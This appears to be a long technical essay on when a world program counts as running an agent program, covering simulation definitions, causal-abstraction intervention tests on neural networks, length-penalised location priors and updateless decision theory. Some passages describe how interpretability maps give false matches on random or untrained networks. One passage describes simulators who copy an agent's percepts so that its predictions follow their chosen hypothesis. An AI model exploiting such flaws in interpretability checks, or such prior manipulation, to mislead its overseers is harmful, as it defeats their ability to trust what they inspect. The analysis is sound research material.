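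Their definition compares configurations, which are complete descriptions of a Turing machine at one step, including its tapes, head positions and internal state. A machine T′ simulates a machine T if a single decoding function φ, from a permitted set S, recovers T's run from that of T′ on every input. When φ is applied to each configuration of T′ in turn, it returns either a configuration of T or nothing, and the configurations it returns must be T's run in order. This avoids the timetable problem because φ can return T's next configuration whenever T′ completes that step.

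Textbook universal machines, which can run any other machine from a description of it, satisfy this definition with a very simple φ. Krumm and Müller conjecture that every universal machine simulates a large class of machines in this sense, though the class can't include all machines. For example, a machine might read an input of n bits, compute the 2^n-th prime, and then print nothing. A universal machine could recognise that machine's description and print nothing straight away, without computing the prime.

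Which machines count as simulating T depends on S, the set of functions allowed as φ. If S contains only the function that leaves a configuration unchanged, a machine simulates only machines that go through exactly the same configurations. If S contains every computable function, a clock that ignores its input and counts steps simulates every machine. Given a configuration of the clock, φ reads the input and the count t, then runs T for t steps. Limiting φ to linear time doesn't prevent this, because the clock can have t marks on its tape after t steps, and φ can run one step of T for each mark it reads.

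A limit on φ can also exclude real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that works step by step but encrypts every bit on T's work tape except the one it is using. The key bits take exponential time to compute, and the machine erases each one after use. φ generally has to break the encryption to recover T's whole configuration. Their argument is informal and rests on three explicit assumptions, but together with the clock it makes a good case against defining simulation by how easy it is to decode.

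They propose instead that φ should preserve structure. If two configurations of T are close together, and some configuration of the simulating machine decodes to one of them, then a nearby configuration should decode to the other. The clock fails this, as a counting argument shows:

1. Let T be a universal machine. Among the inputs of n bits on which it halts, choose the one with the longest output, and call the length of that output N.
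2. Flipping one bit of this output gives N different configurations, each as close as possible to the original.
3. Fewer than 2 to the power of (n + 3k) configurations of the clock lie within a distance k of the one that decodes to the original.
4. N grows faster than any computable function of n, so for large n there are too few nearby clock configurations to go round, even when k is enormous.

Structure preservation would also exclude the computer-free physics simulation, since flipping one decoded bit could no longer require rebuilding the world. But we would still need interventions, because if A takes no input, a recording of its run preserves structure too: changing one recorded bit changes one decoded bit. To rule out the recording, we also have to let the altered world run on and check whether it still follows A.

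Krumm and Müller leave "close" undefined. They doubt that counting differing bits is the right measure and suggest that the right one may have to depend on the machine. Until someone supplies a measure, the proposal doesn't meet the first standard for a test, which is that A and the world program alone determine the answer.

### The same test on neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks already use a form of the intervention test, with the network in place of the world and a simple algorithm in place of A. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a small network with hand-picked weights that implements an algorithm because the two have the same counterfactual behaviour. When a network learns its own weights for the same task, inspecting them doesn't reveal whether it implements the algorithm. Researchers therefore learn a map from the network's activations, the numbers its units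 produce, to the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations that the map matches to one variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, causal demands of this kind do not block the argument that everything computes everything if the maps are unrestricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports this theorem and notes that people had presumed the opposite. One condition is that different inputs lead to different activations, so a powerful enough map can work out the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. Another is that the activations can produce every output, so the map can translate an altered variable back into activations that give the required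 result.

They also found this in experiments on a task where a language model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Their maps matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights, with 100 percent accuracy under interventions. The maps could also match the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

The general theorem no longer applies if the map is restricted to linear functions, which can only rotate, stretch and mix activations in fixed proportions, but some false matches are still possible. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", to which someone adds a unit with no outgoing connections. The unit is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A linear map can pick out a direction halfway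 between this unit and the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Copying the value along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then pushes the verb towards the plural, so the subject's gender appears to control the verb although the model never uses it. In experiments, a standard search method found false features of this type in trained models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers.

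The strict rule for bit-to-pattern embedding gives some protection here, because it would also require the verb to change when we alter only the useless unit. But a classifier could label that change invalid. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient. The guarded copy of A casts doubt on whether it is even necessary, at least if the question is whether a computation takes place.

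### Verdicts and decidability

The table assumes that bit-to-pattern embedding uses the looser rule, which allows only changes that leave the readings of A's other bits alone.

| Test | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, taken literally |
| Bit-to-bit with interventions | Yes | If it keeps A's bits and a steady pace | No | If the interpreter keeps a steady pace |
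| Bit-to-pattern | Yes | If it keeps a steady pace | No | If the interpreter keeps a steady pace |
| Pattern-to-pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an intervention may rewrite the whole run | Yes |

Bit-to-pattern embedding matches intuition most closely. It finds the count in World 2 even when the count is written in another notation, and it rejects both World 3 and the variant that plays back a recording of A. Storing A's entire trace as a table in the map got around the limit on running time, but it doesn't help here.

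No algorithm can decide the test for every world program. A world may call A only after some other program halts, so deciding the test in general would require solving the halting problem, as with the subroutine test.

A match can be easier to confirm. The A that counts primes has a finite trace, so a map for it is a finite table. If A also stops after every intervention, we can check a proposed table in finite time by trying every intervention. The number of interventions grows quickly, though, since 20 bits allow more than a million combinations of flips. If a match exists, we will eventually find it by going through all possible tables while running the world for longer and longer, but otherwise the search may never end.

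Even this fails if some intervention makes A loop forever. Running the two programs side by side for a finite time can then reveal a mismatch, but it cannot prove that they will always agree.

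## Charging for the length of the location

Instead of banning suspicious maps, we can allow all of them and charge for their length. A hypothesis then has two parts. A world program p computes a world's history, and an extraction program q reads that history and outputs one agent's location, percepts or trace. The hypothesis gets the weight

2^−(length of p + length of q),

so every extra bit in either part halves it.

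An agent with a universal prior already does something like this. We can join p and q into a single program that feeds the history to q as p produces it. If q extracts percepts, the joint program prints them, and the prior gives the joint program about the weight above. The joint program is only a few bits longer than p and q combined, mainly because it has to mark where p ends.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) also says a complete theory should minimise the combined length, and uses the history of astronomy to show why the second part, the location, matters. Copernicus's model made the planets' motion simpler to describe, but it no longer put the Earth in a special place, so we also have to say which planet we live on. This takes 3 bits with eight planets, and picking out one person among eight billion takes 33. These are few bits for what the larger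 theory explains, but the number needed grows with the size of the universe.

### A map that contains the agent

Two bits of a world are enough to embed A if there is no charge for the map's length, because the map can run A itself. Such a map has to include A's code or something else that produces it, and the charge counts that added length.

Suppose A's code takes 10,000 bits to write down directly. Suppose also that a physical world's laws and starting state fit into 2,000 bits, and that someone in this world eventually writes A and runs it. An honest extraction program for this world takes 1,000 bits, of which 300 give the time and place and 700 explain how to read electrical charges as A's bits.

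| World program | Extraction program | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world (2,000) | Address and decoder (1,000) | 3,000 |
| Physical world (2,000) | A's code (10,000) | 12,000 |
| One blinking cell (50) | A's code (10,000) | 10,050 |
| World with A's code in its text (10,300) | Address (200) | 10,500 |
| One blinking cell (50) | Physical world, address and decoder (3,000) | 3,050 |

In the physical world, the genuine address is 9,000 bits shorter than the map that contains A's code, so the address is favored by a factor of 2^9,000.

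The comparison between different worlds is less reassuring. A really runs in the world that has A's code in its text, as in World 1. But this hypothesis is 450 bits longer than the one where a cell blinks and the extraction program runs A. The code takes 10,000 bits whether it is in the world's text or in the extraction program, and the blinking cell adds very little.

The last row is only 50 bits longer than the first. Its extraction program ignores the blinking cell, simulates the physical world, and finds A in the simulation. Since only the total length counts, we can move a whole world from p to q with almost no penalty. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the move doesn't affect prediction, but it means we can't use the total length to tell whether A runs in the world program or in the extraction program.

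We can repair this by fixing the world program and counting how many bits its history saves in finding A. Finding A takes 3,000 bits without the physical world's history and 1,000 with it, so the history saves 2,000. The blinking cell's history saves none. However, a log of A's run on a disk in the physical world could save just as many bits as the run itself, so a length charge doesn't distinguish a computation from a recording of it.

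### The program that runs everything

World 4 runs every program in turn. Suppose its interpreter and loop take 500 bits. One of the programs is the physical world, so World 4 also contains A, but an extraction program now has to specify which program that is.

Naming the physical world's program takes about as many bits as writing it out. If we number all programs in order of length, a program of 2,000 bits has a number with about 2,000 binary digits. Some programs might have a shorter name, but then the name plus the interpreter would be a shorter program for the same world. World 4 therefore needs a little over 3,500 bits: 500 for the loop, 2,000 for the name, 1,000 for the address and decoder, and a few to pick one program's steps out of the interleaved run. The direct hypothesis needs only 3,000 bits, so it weighs at least 2 to the power of 500 times as much.

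The two hypotheses also make the same predictions. When locations with longer addresses are penalized more, percepts count against locations inside World 4, and the agent learns as much as it would from a list of separate worlds. An agent seemed to learn nothing from World 4 because no percept could count against World 4 itself.

Hutter makes the same argument about a multiverse of all computable universes. Knowing our position in it amounts to knowing the program of our own universe, so finding that position is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of physics. His most extreme example is the string formed by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. It contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But the record, read as a binary number u, is the u-th number in the list, so giving its position means writing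 out the whole record.

Penalizing length also handles the causality soup, the program that evaluates all Boolean expressions. Its map has to compute which expression corresponds to each of A's bits, so it must contain A's code, which adds to its length.

### Percepts, moments and stored data

The proposals that charge for location differ in what they locate. Hutter locates the observer's subjective experience, which here means the stream of percepts. Any q that prints the right stream qualifies, whether or not the world runs a particular agent program.

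UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") locates something shorter, an observer-moment, which is a piece of conscious experience so brief that nothing perceptibly changes during it. The weight, or measure, of an observer-moment is the probability that a universal machine prints it when given a random program. Under the self-selection assumption, you should reason as if your present moment were chosen at random from all observer-moments, with those of greater measure more likely. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, Wei Dai first proposed the idea on a mailing list called the everything-list. Finney (2005) describes it on the same list in *UD + ASSA*.

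Finney strongly suspects that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. The definition doesn't require this split. A shorter program might produce the experience without creating a separate world, and then there would be no address length to discuss.

He also admits that his rule for linking measure to experience is vague, since it seems to suggest that you might be a table or the number 3. He therefore considers only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. Someone must then judge which objects are similar, without using A's source code.

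Kosoy's early work is closer to the question about code. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, an essay from 2014, uses a decoder that reads the agent's program out of the universe's history, for example from the memory of a certain machine at the first step. The decoder relies on an "innate model", a rough description of the universe that the agent starts with and that already says where the machine is. A hypothesis of length L gets the weight

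2^−L · (1 − e^(−T/t)),

where T is how long the hypothesis stays compatible with the innate model and t is how long the agent expects the model to hold. A hypothesis that contradicts the innate model immediately gets no weight. So the essay doesn't search for the agent in arbitrary programs. It stipulates the location for a while and lets the agent learn the rest.

QACI, Leake and Persson's plan for giving an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics, refers to a file on a real computer, so the mathematics has to locate that data among all computable worlds. In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, they call such a file a blob, a string of bits of known length. They look for a pair of programs, one that splits a state of the world into the blob and everything else, and another that puts the two back together. If the blob contains a question, we can swap in a different question of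 the same length and look for the answer in the future of the altered world.

The second program makes this similar to an intervention test. An extraction program that just printed a stored copy of the blob would keep printing it after the swap. But we can still construct a false match by taking any stretch of the world's memory that has the right length and flipping each bit that differs from the blob. The flips are reversible, so swaps work too. The mask that records which bits to flip is as long as the blob, so a length charge excludes it only if the blob is much longer than an honest address. To identify the right world, Leake and Persson plan to use very large pieces of data, which might include the AI's own code and a dump of Wikipedia.

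Both programs are also penalized for running time. This discourages moving a whole world into the extraction program, which a length penalty alone allows. Each answer also carries a signature, a string that takes longer to compute than an honest extraction program's time budget allows. An extraction program within that budget must find the signature in the world instead of calculating it. Extraction programs can share a description of how to read a certain laptop's memory, so each is penalized only for the length of a date and a memory range.

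QACI can find a blob even when nothing is running. Leake and Persson considered also locating the AI's running code, to tie the blobs more closely to the AI, but were unsure whether this would help much with the failures that concern them.

### Copies with long addresses

Some cosmological theories predict Boltzmann brains, which form when particles fluctuate by chance into the arrangement of a brain. They usually fall apart at once. In a universe that lasts long enough, they could vastly outnumber ordinary brains, and some would have exactly your memories. Kosoy's essay argues that an agent with a prior that favors shorter descriptions wouldn't think it was a Boltzmann brain, because specifying such a brain's location in the universe takes a long description. The essay says this argument is probably not original.

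A long address makes each Boltzmann brain unlikely, but we also have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Suppose a universe has 2 to the power of 1,000 places. An address that numbers the places takes 1,000 bits, so each place gets a probability of 2 to the power of −1,000. If 2 to the power of 700 of them contain a Boltzmann brain like yours, their probabilities add up to 2 to the power of −300, the same as for one ordinary brain with a 300-bit address.

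The copies' total contribution therefore depends on the fraction of places they occupy. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, attributes a similar rule to Dai, in which a universe contributes its measure times the fraction of its resources that the observer-moment takes up. The rule supports Kosoy's conclusion if the fluctuations are close to random. A particular brain state that takes n bits to write down then appears in about one in 2^n places. All its Boltzmann copies together contribute about as much as a program that stores the state, which is a tiny amount because n is enormous for a brain.

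In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at every quantum event and each outcome happens in some branch. Under this rule, an observer's address then has to include the branch, which takes roughly one bit for every event with two equally likely outcomes. Finney concludes that an observer in such a universe has a measure of practically zero, and credits this objection to Dai as well.

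A single universe with truly random events does no better, because its program has to store the outcomes. One remaining option is a universe whose apparent randomness comes from a short pseudo-random formula, with a small seed that has determined everything since before the big bang. Another is that we somehow exist in most of the branches. Finney finds none of the solutions very attractive. These are strong conclusions about physics to draw from a rule for coding addresses, and they seem at least as good a reason to doubt the rule.

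### Actions and percepts from one program

Some hypotheses generate actions and percepts together, such as the universes of Meulemans and colleagues and those of Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI. They don't count the length of the agent's location separately. If such a program computes a physical world along the way, it must also contain code that finds the agent there, and the prior penalizes the length of the whole program.

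The agent keeps the programs that match its actions and percepts so far, which checks that they reproduce its behaviour but not that they run its code. Suppose A has made 100 yes-or-no choices. A program can store them in 100 bits, while including A's code takes 10,000. If no shorter rule explains the choices, the stored list stays shorter until A has made about 10,000 of them. A program that runs A then becomes the better explanation, but so does any program of similar length that always chooses as A does, and no further data can distinguish the two. For the A that counts primes and acts only once, a program that does the count and a program that stores a 1 produce the same record.

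The agent doesn't use its own source code here either. When it considers returning 2, it keeps the programs that print 2. If A actually returns 1, none of these programs runs A faithfully and reports its output, so the agent is predicting the consequences of returning 2 from worlds that don't contain it.

The difficulty is greater for ideal agents. Their choices depend on the universal prior, which isn't computable, so there may be no program that runs them.

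### Lengths that depend on the machine

The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Finney worries that one machine could make heads more likely on a coin flip and another could make tails more likely. He hopes that one machine will prove to be the natural one for measuring length, but concedes that this sounds unlikely. Dai came to share the worry. In a 2007 post reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he says we don't even know what a justification for choosing one machine would look like.

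The usual reply, that enough data will outweigh the constant by which lengths can differ between machines, works for predicting percepts but not for choosing between locations where the percepts are identical. Suppose two robots have the same code and the same percepts, in bays 1 and 1,000 of a warehouse. If the address includes the bay number in binary, the second robot's address is 9 bits longer, so each robot should think it's 512 times more likely to be in bay 1 than in bay 1,000. On a machine that counts the bays from the other end, the preference reverses, and neither robot can ever observe anything that would show which preference is right.

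The constant also matters when A is small. The code that counts primes might take 200 bits, while translating between two machines might take thousands. The choice of machine can then determine whether an address in World 2 is shorter than A's code, and so whether World 2 counts as containing A. A constant of that size hardly matters for a program of many millions of bits.

Even with a fixed machine, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest extraction program in every case. As with the search for a map that survives interventions, running all the candidates in parallel can confirm that a short program extracts A, but in general it can't confirm that no short program does.

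When Finney first set out UDASSA, he said approximating the measure seemed good enough. Five days later he was less comfortable, because if measure determines what we experience, we experience the effects of an uncomputable formula. Dai objects that the prior also gives no weight to uncomputable worlds, so an AI programmed with UDASSA could never come to believe in an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever it observed.

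### Copies that someone made easy to find

Some steps have much shorter addresses than their neighbours. A typical step near number 2^1000 takes about 1,000 bits to name, but step 2^1000 itself takes perhaps a few dozen, because we only need to write "1,000" and an instruction to raise 2 to that power.

Suppose the inhabitants of a world with a 500-bit program want to influence an agent in our world. They simulate the agent and, starting at a round-numbered step, write its percepts into the first cell of their world's memory. A short extraction program can read them there, so this hypothesis might take only 600 bits, compared to 3,000 for the true one. It matches everything the agent has seen so far. After a moment of their choosing, the simulators write whatever they want the agent to expect, and the agent's predictions follow the shorter hypothesis.

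The simulators first have to decide which agent to copy. If they copy many, the extraction program has to specify which one to read, and copying all of them would bring back the full length penalty for an address in World 4. They gain an advantage only if they can guess which agents are worth influencing and give those the short addresses.

Leake and Persson try to protect QACI against attackers who copy a blob. If an extraction program works on several states of a world, they prefer the one closest in time, which favors the original over a later forgery. This doesn't help with a separate world in which the forgery is the only match. But their sketch of physics also reduces the weight of a step in proportion to the square of its number, so step 2^1000 gets a weight of about 2^−2000, however short its name is. The same rule reduces the weight of honest agents who live late in their world's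 history, by about 400 bits at step 10^60.

### Whether the observer's weight should matter

Dai's other objection to UDASSA doesn't depend on how we measure addresses. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded your brain to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you. Either way, you then have to guess whether it landed on 0, and your family receives money if you are right. All the copies run identically, so they all give the same answer.

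The ten outcomes together contain 100 copies of you, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. Self-selection therefore gives a probability of 0.91 that it landed on 0. Dai would still guess that it didn't, because that guess gets his family the money in nine of the ten outcomes.

Some readers replied that the two judgements don't conflict. You can be 91 percent sure that the die landed on 0 and still guess otherwise, since your family gets paid once per world, not once per copy. Another reader disputed the 0.91, arguing that naming one of the copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, so the copies share the weight a single one would have had, and the probability that the die landed on 0 stays at 0.1. Finney, in contrast, holds that every exact copy adds measure.

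Which of them is right depends on the shortest extraction program. If that program first finds the scientist's computer and then picks a copy, the copies share a fixed weight. If it picks a place in the universe directly, each copy adds its own weight. Nobody knows which program is shortest, and the answer could depend on the choice of universal machine.

To make his guess, Dai only has to know what happens to his family if all the copies answer one way or the other, and how much he cares about each outcome. He concludes that the relevant measure is that of the outcomes linked to a decision, and that it can be subjective. So to choose an answer, the agent needs to know which outcomes follow from what its program returns, but not its own address.

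## Proving that an outcome depends on the agent's output

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) treats a world as relevant to its decision if something in that world follows from the agent's output. It doesn't look for itself in the world, so a world can matter even if nobody could point to the steps where the agent runs.

### Consequences of an output

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai considers a program A that receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and percepts, and must return a string Y. He asks what difference it makes if A returns Y instead of another string Z. Any program that calls A on X then receives Y, and if we know the rest of that program, we can trace how its later steps differ. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of Y.

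Y also has logical consequences. Suppose a program never calls A, but calls another subroutine that always returns the same output as A for the same input. What that program does still depends on what A returns. The same is true if the subroutine always returns the first bit of A's output, or agrees with A only on some inputs. None of these subroutines has to go through any of A's steps.

Dai's agent has a list of world programs P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function over lists of execution histories E1, E2 and so on, with one history for each program. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, the utility function can be a sum with a weight for each program, and these weights act as a prior. To link outputs to histories, Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s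 Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs have the histories E if the agent returns Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is then

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all possible lists of histories, and the agent returns the Y with the highest value.

This formula has no term for the agent's location, but M now has to replace all the earlier tests by detecting that World 2's number depends on A and World 3's doesn't. McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't even specify whether M can read the world programs' source code. The 2009 proposal is not a complete test until someone supplies M.

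### Searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev supplied a replacement for M in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He uses two programs without inputs: agent(), which is our A, returns a number that stands for an action, and world() returns a payoff. The agent has the source code of both and does the following:

1. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length in some formal theory.
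2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "agent()==a implies world()==u", it records a and u.
3. When it has checked every proof, it picks the recorded pair with the highest u and returns that a.

Slepnev tries this on Newcomb's problem. There are two boxes, and the agent can take either the second box alone (output 1) or both (output 2). The first box always contains 1,000. A predictor has put 1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. As a program, this is:

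```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

If agent() returns 1, the second box holds 1,000,000 and the agent takes only that box, so world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the second box is empty and world() returns 1,000. Both proofs are short and don't use the agent's source code. There is no legitimate way to derive 1,001,000, the payoff for taking both boxes when the second is full, because both calls to agent() return the same value.

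The method looks as if it shouldn't work. The agent is a fixed program, so it returns either 1 or 2, and the statement about the other output has a false premise. Any statement of the form "if something false, then u" is true in ordinary logic, whatever u is. But we can show that the agent still returns 1:

1. The search finds the statement that output 1 leads to 1,000,000, so the statement the agent acts on must promise at least that much.
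2. Suppose the agent returned 2. It would have acted on a proven statement that output 2 leads to at least 1,000,000.
3. By returning 2, it would make the premise of this statement true, so world() would have to return at least 1,000,000.
4. But world() returns 1,000 when the agent returns 2, so the theory would have proved something false.

As long as the theory proves only true statements, the agent returns 1. Any statement the agent acts on is reliable because the agent makes the premise true. This reasoning doesn't cover statements about outputs the agent rejects, and in other worlds a spurious proof can make a good output look bad.

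The agent must not learn its output too early. If it proved halfway through the search that it would return 1, it could go on to prove that output 2 leads to a billion. *Notion of preference in ambient control*, a later essay by Vladimir Nesov, therefore distinguishes between what the theory can prove and what the agent can prove before it has to act. The theory can prove what the agent returns by tracing its whole run, but the agent has to stop before it gets that far.

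### Worlds without a control variable

The program for Newcomb's problem is a constant program, which takes no input, so its code alone determines its output. Engineers usually control something by choosing the value of a free variable in a formula, but this program has no such variable. Its two calls to agent() may look like control variables, but Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that we can replace both with the agent's own code, which takes no input either.

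He then changes one call, so that in world2() the line that fills the second box calls agent2(), a predictor that returns the same output as agent() but may have different code. An agent that looks only for its own code finds it in the last line and treats the content of the second box as a fixed amount b. Output 1 seems to pay b and output 2 seems to pay b + 1,000, so the agent returns 2. The predictor also returns 2, so the second box is empty and the agent gets 1,000.

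A proof-searching agent can do better if it can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same output. Then agent()==2 implies that agent2()==2, that the second box is empty, and that world2() returns 1,000, while agent()==1 implies that world2() returns 1,000,000. Nesov calls such a set of implications a moral argument for returning 1.

We can also replace the other call with a third program that provably gives the same answer. The world then no longer contains the agent's code, but the agent decides exactly as before. This step separates the approach from every form of embedding. The approach also covers the person who gets A's number from a formula and bets on it, if the agent can prove the formula correct.

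Nesov thinks an explicit slot for the action can do harm even when the problem comes with one. In a third version, the world takes the action as an input and still calls agent2() to fill the box. The input makes it easy to vary the action while holding the prediction fixed, although the payoff depends on both. His remedy is to plug the agent into the slot, ignore where it was inserted, and derive all the dependencies from the resulting constant program. He calls this ambient control because the agent starts out "nowhere and everywhere" and has to work out where its output makes a difference.

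All this relies on a proof that two different programs give the same output. Such proofs exist in at least some interesting cases. For example, *AI cooperation in practice*, by Slepnev (writing as Cousin it), describes two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program reads the other's source code and searches for a proof that the two will give the same output. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

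Both programs can prove from the code that if a short enough proof of agreement exists, both will find it and cooperate, and so they will agree. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a theory that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S. Slepnev repeats the theorem's proof with explicit limits on proof length, and concludes that with a large enough limit the programs find a proof and cooperate. They can have different code and even different proof systems, if both systems are strong enough.

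These programs were easy to match because each searches for a proof that it agrees with the other. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always agree, and a predictor may well be right about A for reasons nobody can turn into a proof.

### Copies, predictors and percepts

The proof works the same way however many times a world calls A. For example, suppose the two identical robots in bays 1 and 1,000 of the warehouse play the prisoner's dilemma. If both return 1, each gets 2 points. If both return 2, each gets 1. If they differ, the one that returned 2 gets 3 and the other gets nothing. "A returns 1" implies that both robots return 1 and each gets 2 points, while "A returns 2" implies that each gets 1. Neither statement leads to an unequal outcome, so A returns 1, which earns more points than returning 2.

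Here neither robot has to know, or even guess, which bay it is in. With a penalty on the length of the address, each robot favoured one bay only because of the choice of universal machine. cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, describes the attitude as "You're all your copies at once", and in a comment compares the agent to a sorting algorithm called on the list (1, 3, 2). The algorithm is in every universe that runs it on that list, and there is no further fact about which one it is in.

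The preference between the bays can still come back in another form. Suppose output 1 gives 10 points to the robot in bay 1 and nothing to the other, while output 2 does the reverse. The agent can prove who gets what, but not whose points count for more. The utility function has to specify that, but the preference then at least depends openly on what the agent values rather than on the length of a program.

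One of Dai's examples shows how an agent can learn from percepts without ever asking where it is. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and the world program draws them one by one in each of the 3,628,800 possible orders. Before every draw, it calls the agent with the colours drawn so far, and the agent returns a probability that the next ball is red. The score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual colour, and the agent wants the highest average score over all orders.

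When the agent's input is a single red ball, its answer can affect the score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of those orders, so the best answer is 806,400/1,814,400, or 4/9. A person who updated on the first ball would give the same probability. The agent reaches it without ruling out any orders, because the other orders only add a constant to the total score.

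Percepts therefore pick out the worlds, and the moments in them, where the present output makes a difference, as an address was supposed to do. But the input alone doesn't pick out everything relevant, because somebody may be simulating A on this same input in a world where the input is false, and that world counts too.

An agent can also go wrong by choosing its output for each input separately. If two copies of a program see different lights and get a reward only for walking through different doors, the best door for one copy depends on the program's output for the other light. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, M(f, E) replaces M(X, Y, E). The agent can find the best mapping before it receives any input, then look up the output for the input it gets.

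### Running A when nothing depends on it

Slepnev's algorithm can't distinguish a world that runs A to the end, erases the result and returns 5 from a world that never runs A and just returns 5. In both worlds, the agent can prove that output 1 leads to 5 and that output 2 leads to 5.

This doesn't seem to be a flaw when the method is used to make a decision, because neither output can improve such a world and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. But the method can't tell us whether the world runs A, and an embedding test that survives interventions is better for that. Whether the world runs A can matter even to a decision. For example, an agent might care whether certain computations take place because they amount to somebody suffering, and would want to know that a world runs them even if it throws away the result.

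Dai's version can represent this concern because its utility function applies to whole execution histories, and the history of the erasing world contains A's output until the erasure. But defining that utility function would require a way to identify the relevant computation in a history. The embedding tests were meant to solve this same problem, so UDT would only move it into the utility function.

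The method also does not detect dependence on anything about A except its output. In the game Soares describes, a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's computation produces too much heat. An agent that always completes its search produces the same heat whichever number it returns. If that is too much heat, the agent can correctly prove that every output wins no prize, but it cannot prove what would happen with a shorter search.

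### The four worlds with payoffs

We can apply the test to the four worlds by adding a payoff of 10 if the world writes 1 and 20 if it writes 2. A still counts the primes below 100, and someone who hasn't done the count tries to prove what follows from each output.

| | If A returns 1 | If A returns 2 | Does the payoff depend on A's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| World 2 | 10 | 20 | Yes, if the proof that the rewritten code agrees with A is short enough |
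| World 3 | 10 | 10 | No |
| World 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on where the payoff looks |

In World 1, the proof only requires replacing the call with A's output. In World 2, it requires showing that the world's code, run on its simulated machine, returns the same number as A. The timing of the steps and the notation of the running count don't matter, so this test doesn't miss the matches that embeddings missed. In World 3, A doesn't appear in the proofs. This fits Nesov's description, in a later essay, of some definitions as constant with respect to a given agent because they lead to the same outcome whatever the agent does.

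All three worlds write a 1 and pay 10, but their programs define that number differently, and the definitions determine what one can prove about it. The test can therefore tell World 3 from World 2, which comparing outputs couldn't do.

The verdicts hold only if the limit on proof length is too short to allow counting the primes. A longer proof would show that A returns 1, which would make "if A returns 2, the payoff is 20" provable for World 3 as well, along with the same statement for any other payoff. With primes below 100, a proof that the two programs agree may be only slightly shorter than a proof by counting. With primes below 10^30, it is much shorter, because a general proof that both programs count correctly hardly gets longer, while a proof by counting becomes too long to be feasible.

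World 4 writes both numbers whatever A returns, so a payoff for a 1 appearing anywhere doesn't depend on A. A payoff for what the copy of World 1 inside World 4 writes does depend on A, but its definition has to contain the address of that copy. A third option is to add up the payoffs from all the programs that World 4 runs, each weighted by the universal prior. World 3 is short and has a large weight, but it contributes the same amount for both of A's possible outputs, so it cancels when the agent compares them, leaving only the programs that depend on A.

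### What a length limit makes computable

A limit on length leaves finitely many proofs, and a computer can check each of them, so the search always ends. But there can be too many to check in practice. If proofs are written as strings of bits, a limit of 1,000 bits allows more than 10^301 candidates. Discussing his agent, Slepnev calls it "completely impractical" and suggests that a more realistic program would accept proofs from outside, for example by reading books on game theory.

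The test's answer depends on the theory and the maximum proof length as well as on A and the world program. If someone rewrites World 2 in a more roundabout way, the proof of agreement may exceed the limit, which would change the answer from yes to no even though World 2 still computes the same thing. Raising the limit fixes this but also allows longer proofs about A itself. A failed search therefore never shows that an outcome is independent of A. To show that, the agent needs proofs that all its outputs lead to the same payoff.

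A more powerful agent can even do worse. Slepnev and others discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent and predicts by reasoning about the agent's code. The agent can run the predictor and learn what is in the second box. Taking both boxes then looks better by 1,000. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the second box empty. According to cousin_it, the agent finds no proof that taking one box leads to a prediction of one box, because it doesn't know that it will use only a small fraction of its resources in the search.

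Nesov replied that such a predictor is no different from a rock, since its answer doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the agent therefore misses nothing. Dai disagreed thirteen years later because the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent. Dai's argument is stronger, given what the test is for. The predictor's answer is about A and would be different for another kind of agent, so a test that treats it the same as World 3's stored 1 leaves out something that intuition counts as dependence.

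Removing the limit altogether gives a cleaner theory that no ordinary program can carry out. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017) presents it with sentences of arithmetic in place of programs. The agent is a sentence A, the outcome it wants to make true is a sentence O, and A is defined by

A ↔ □(A → O),

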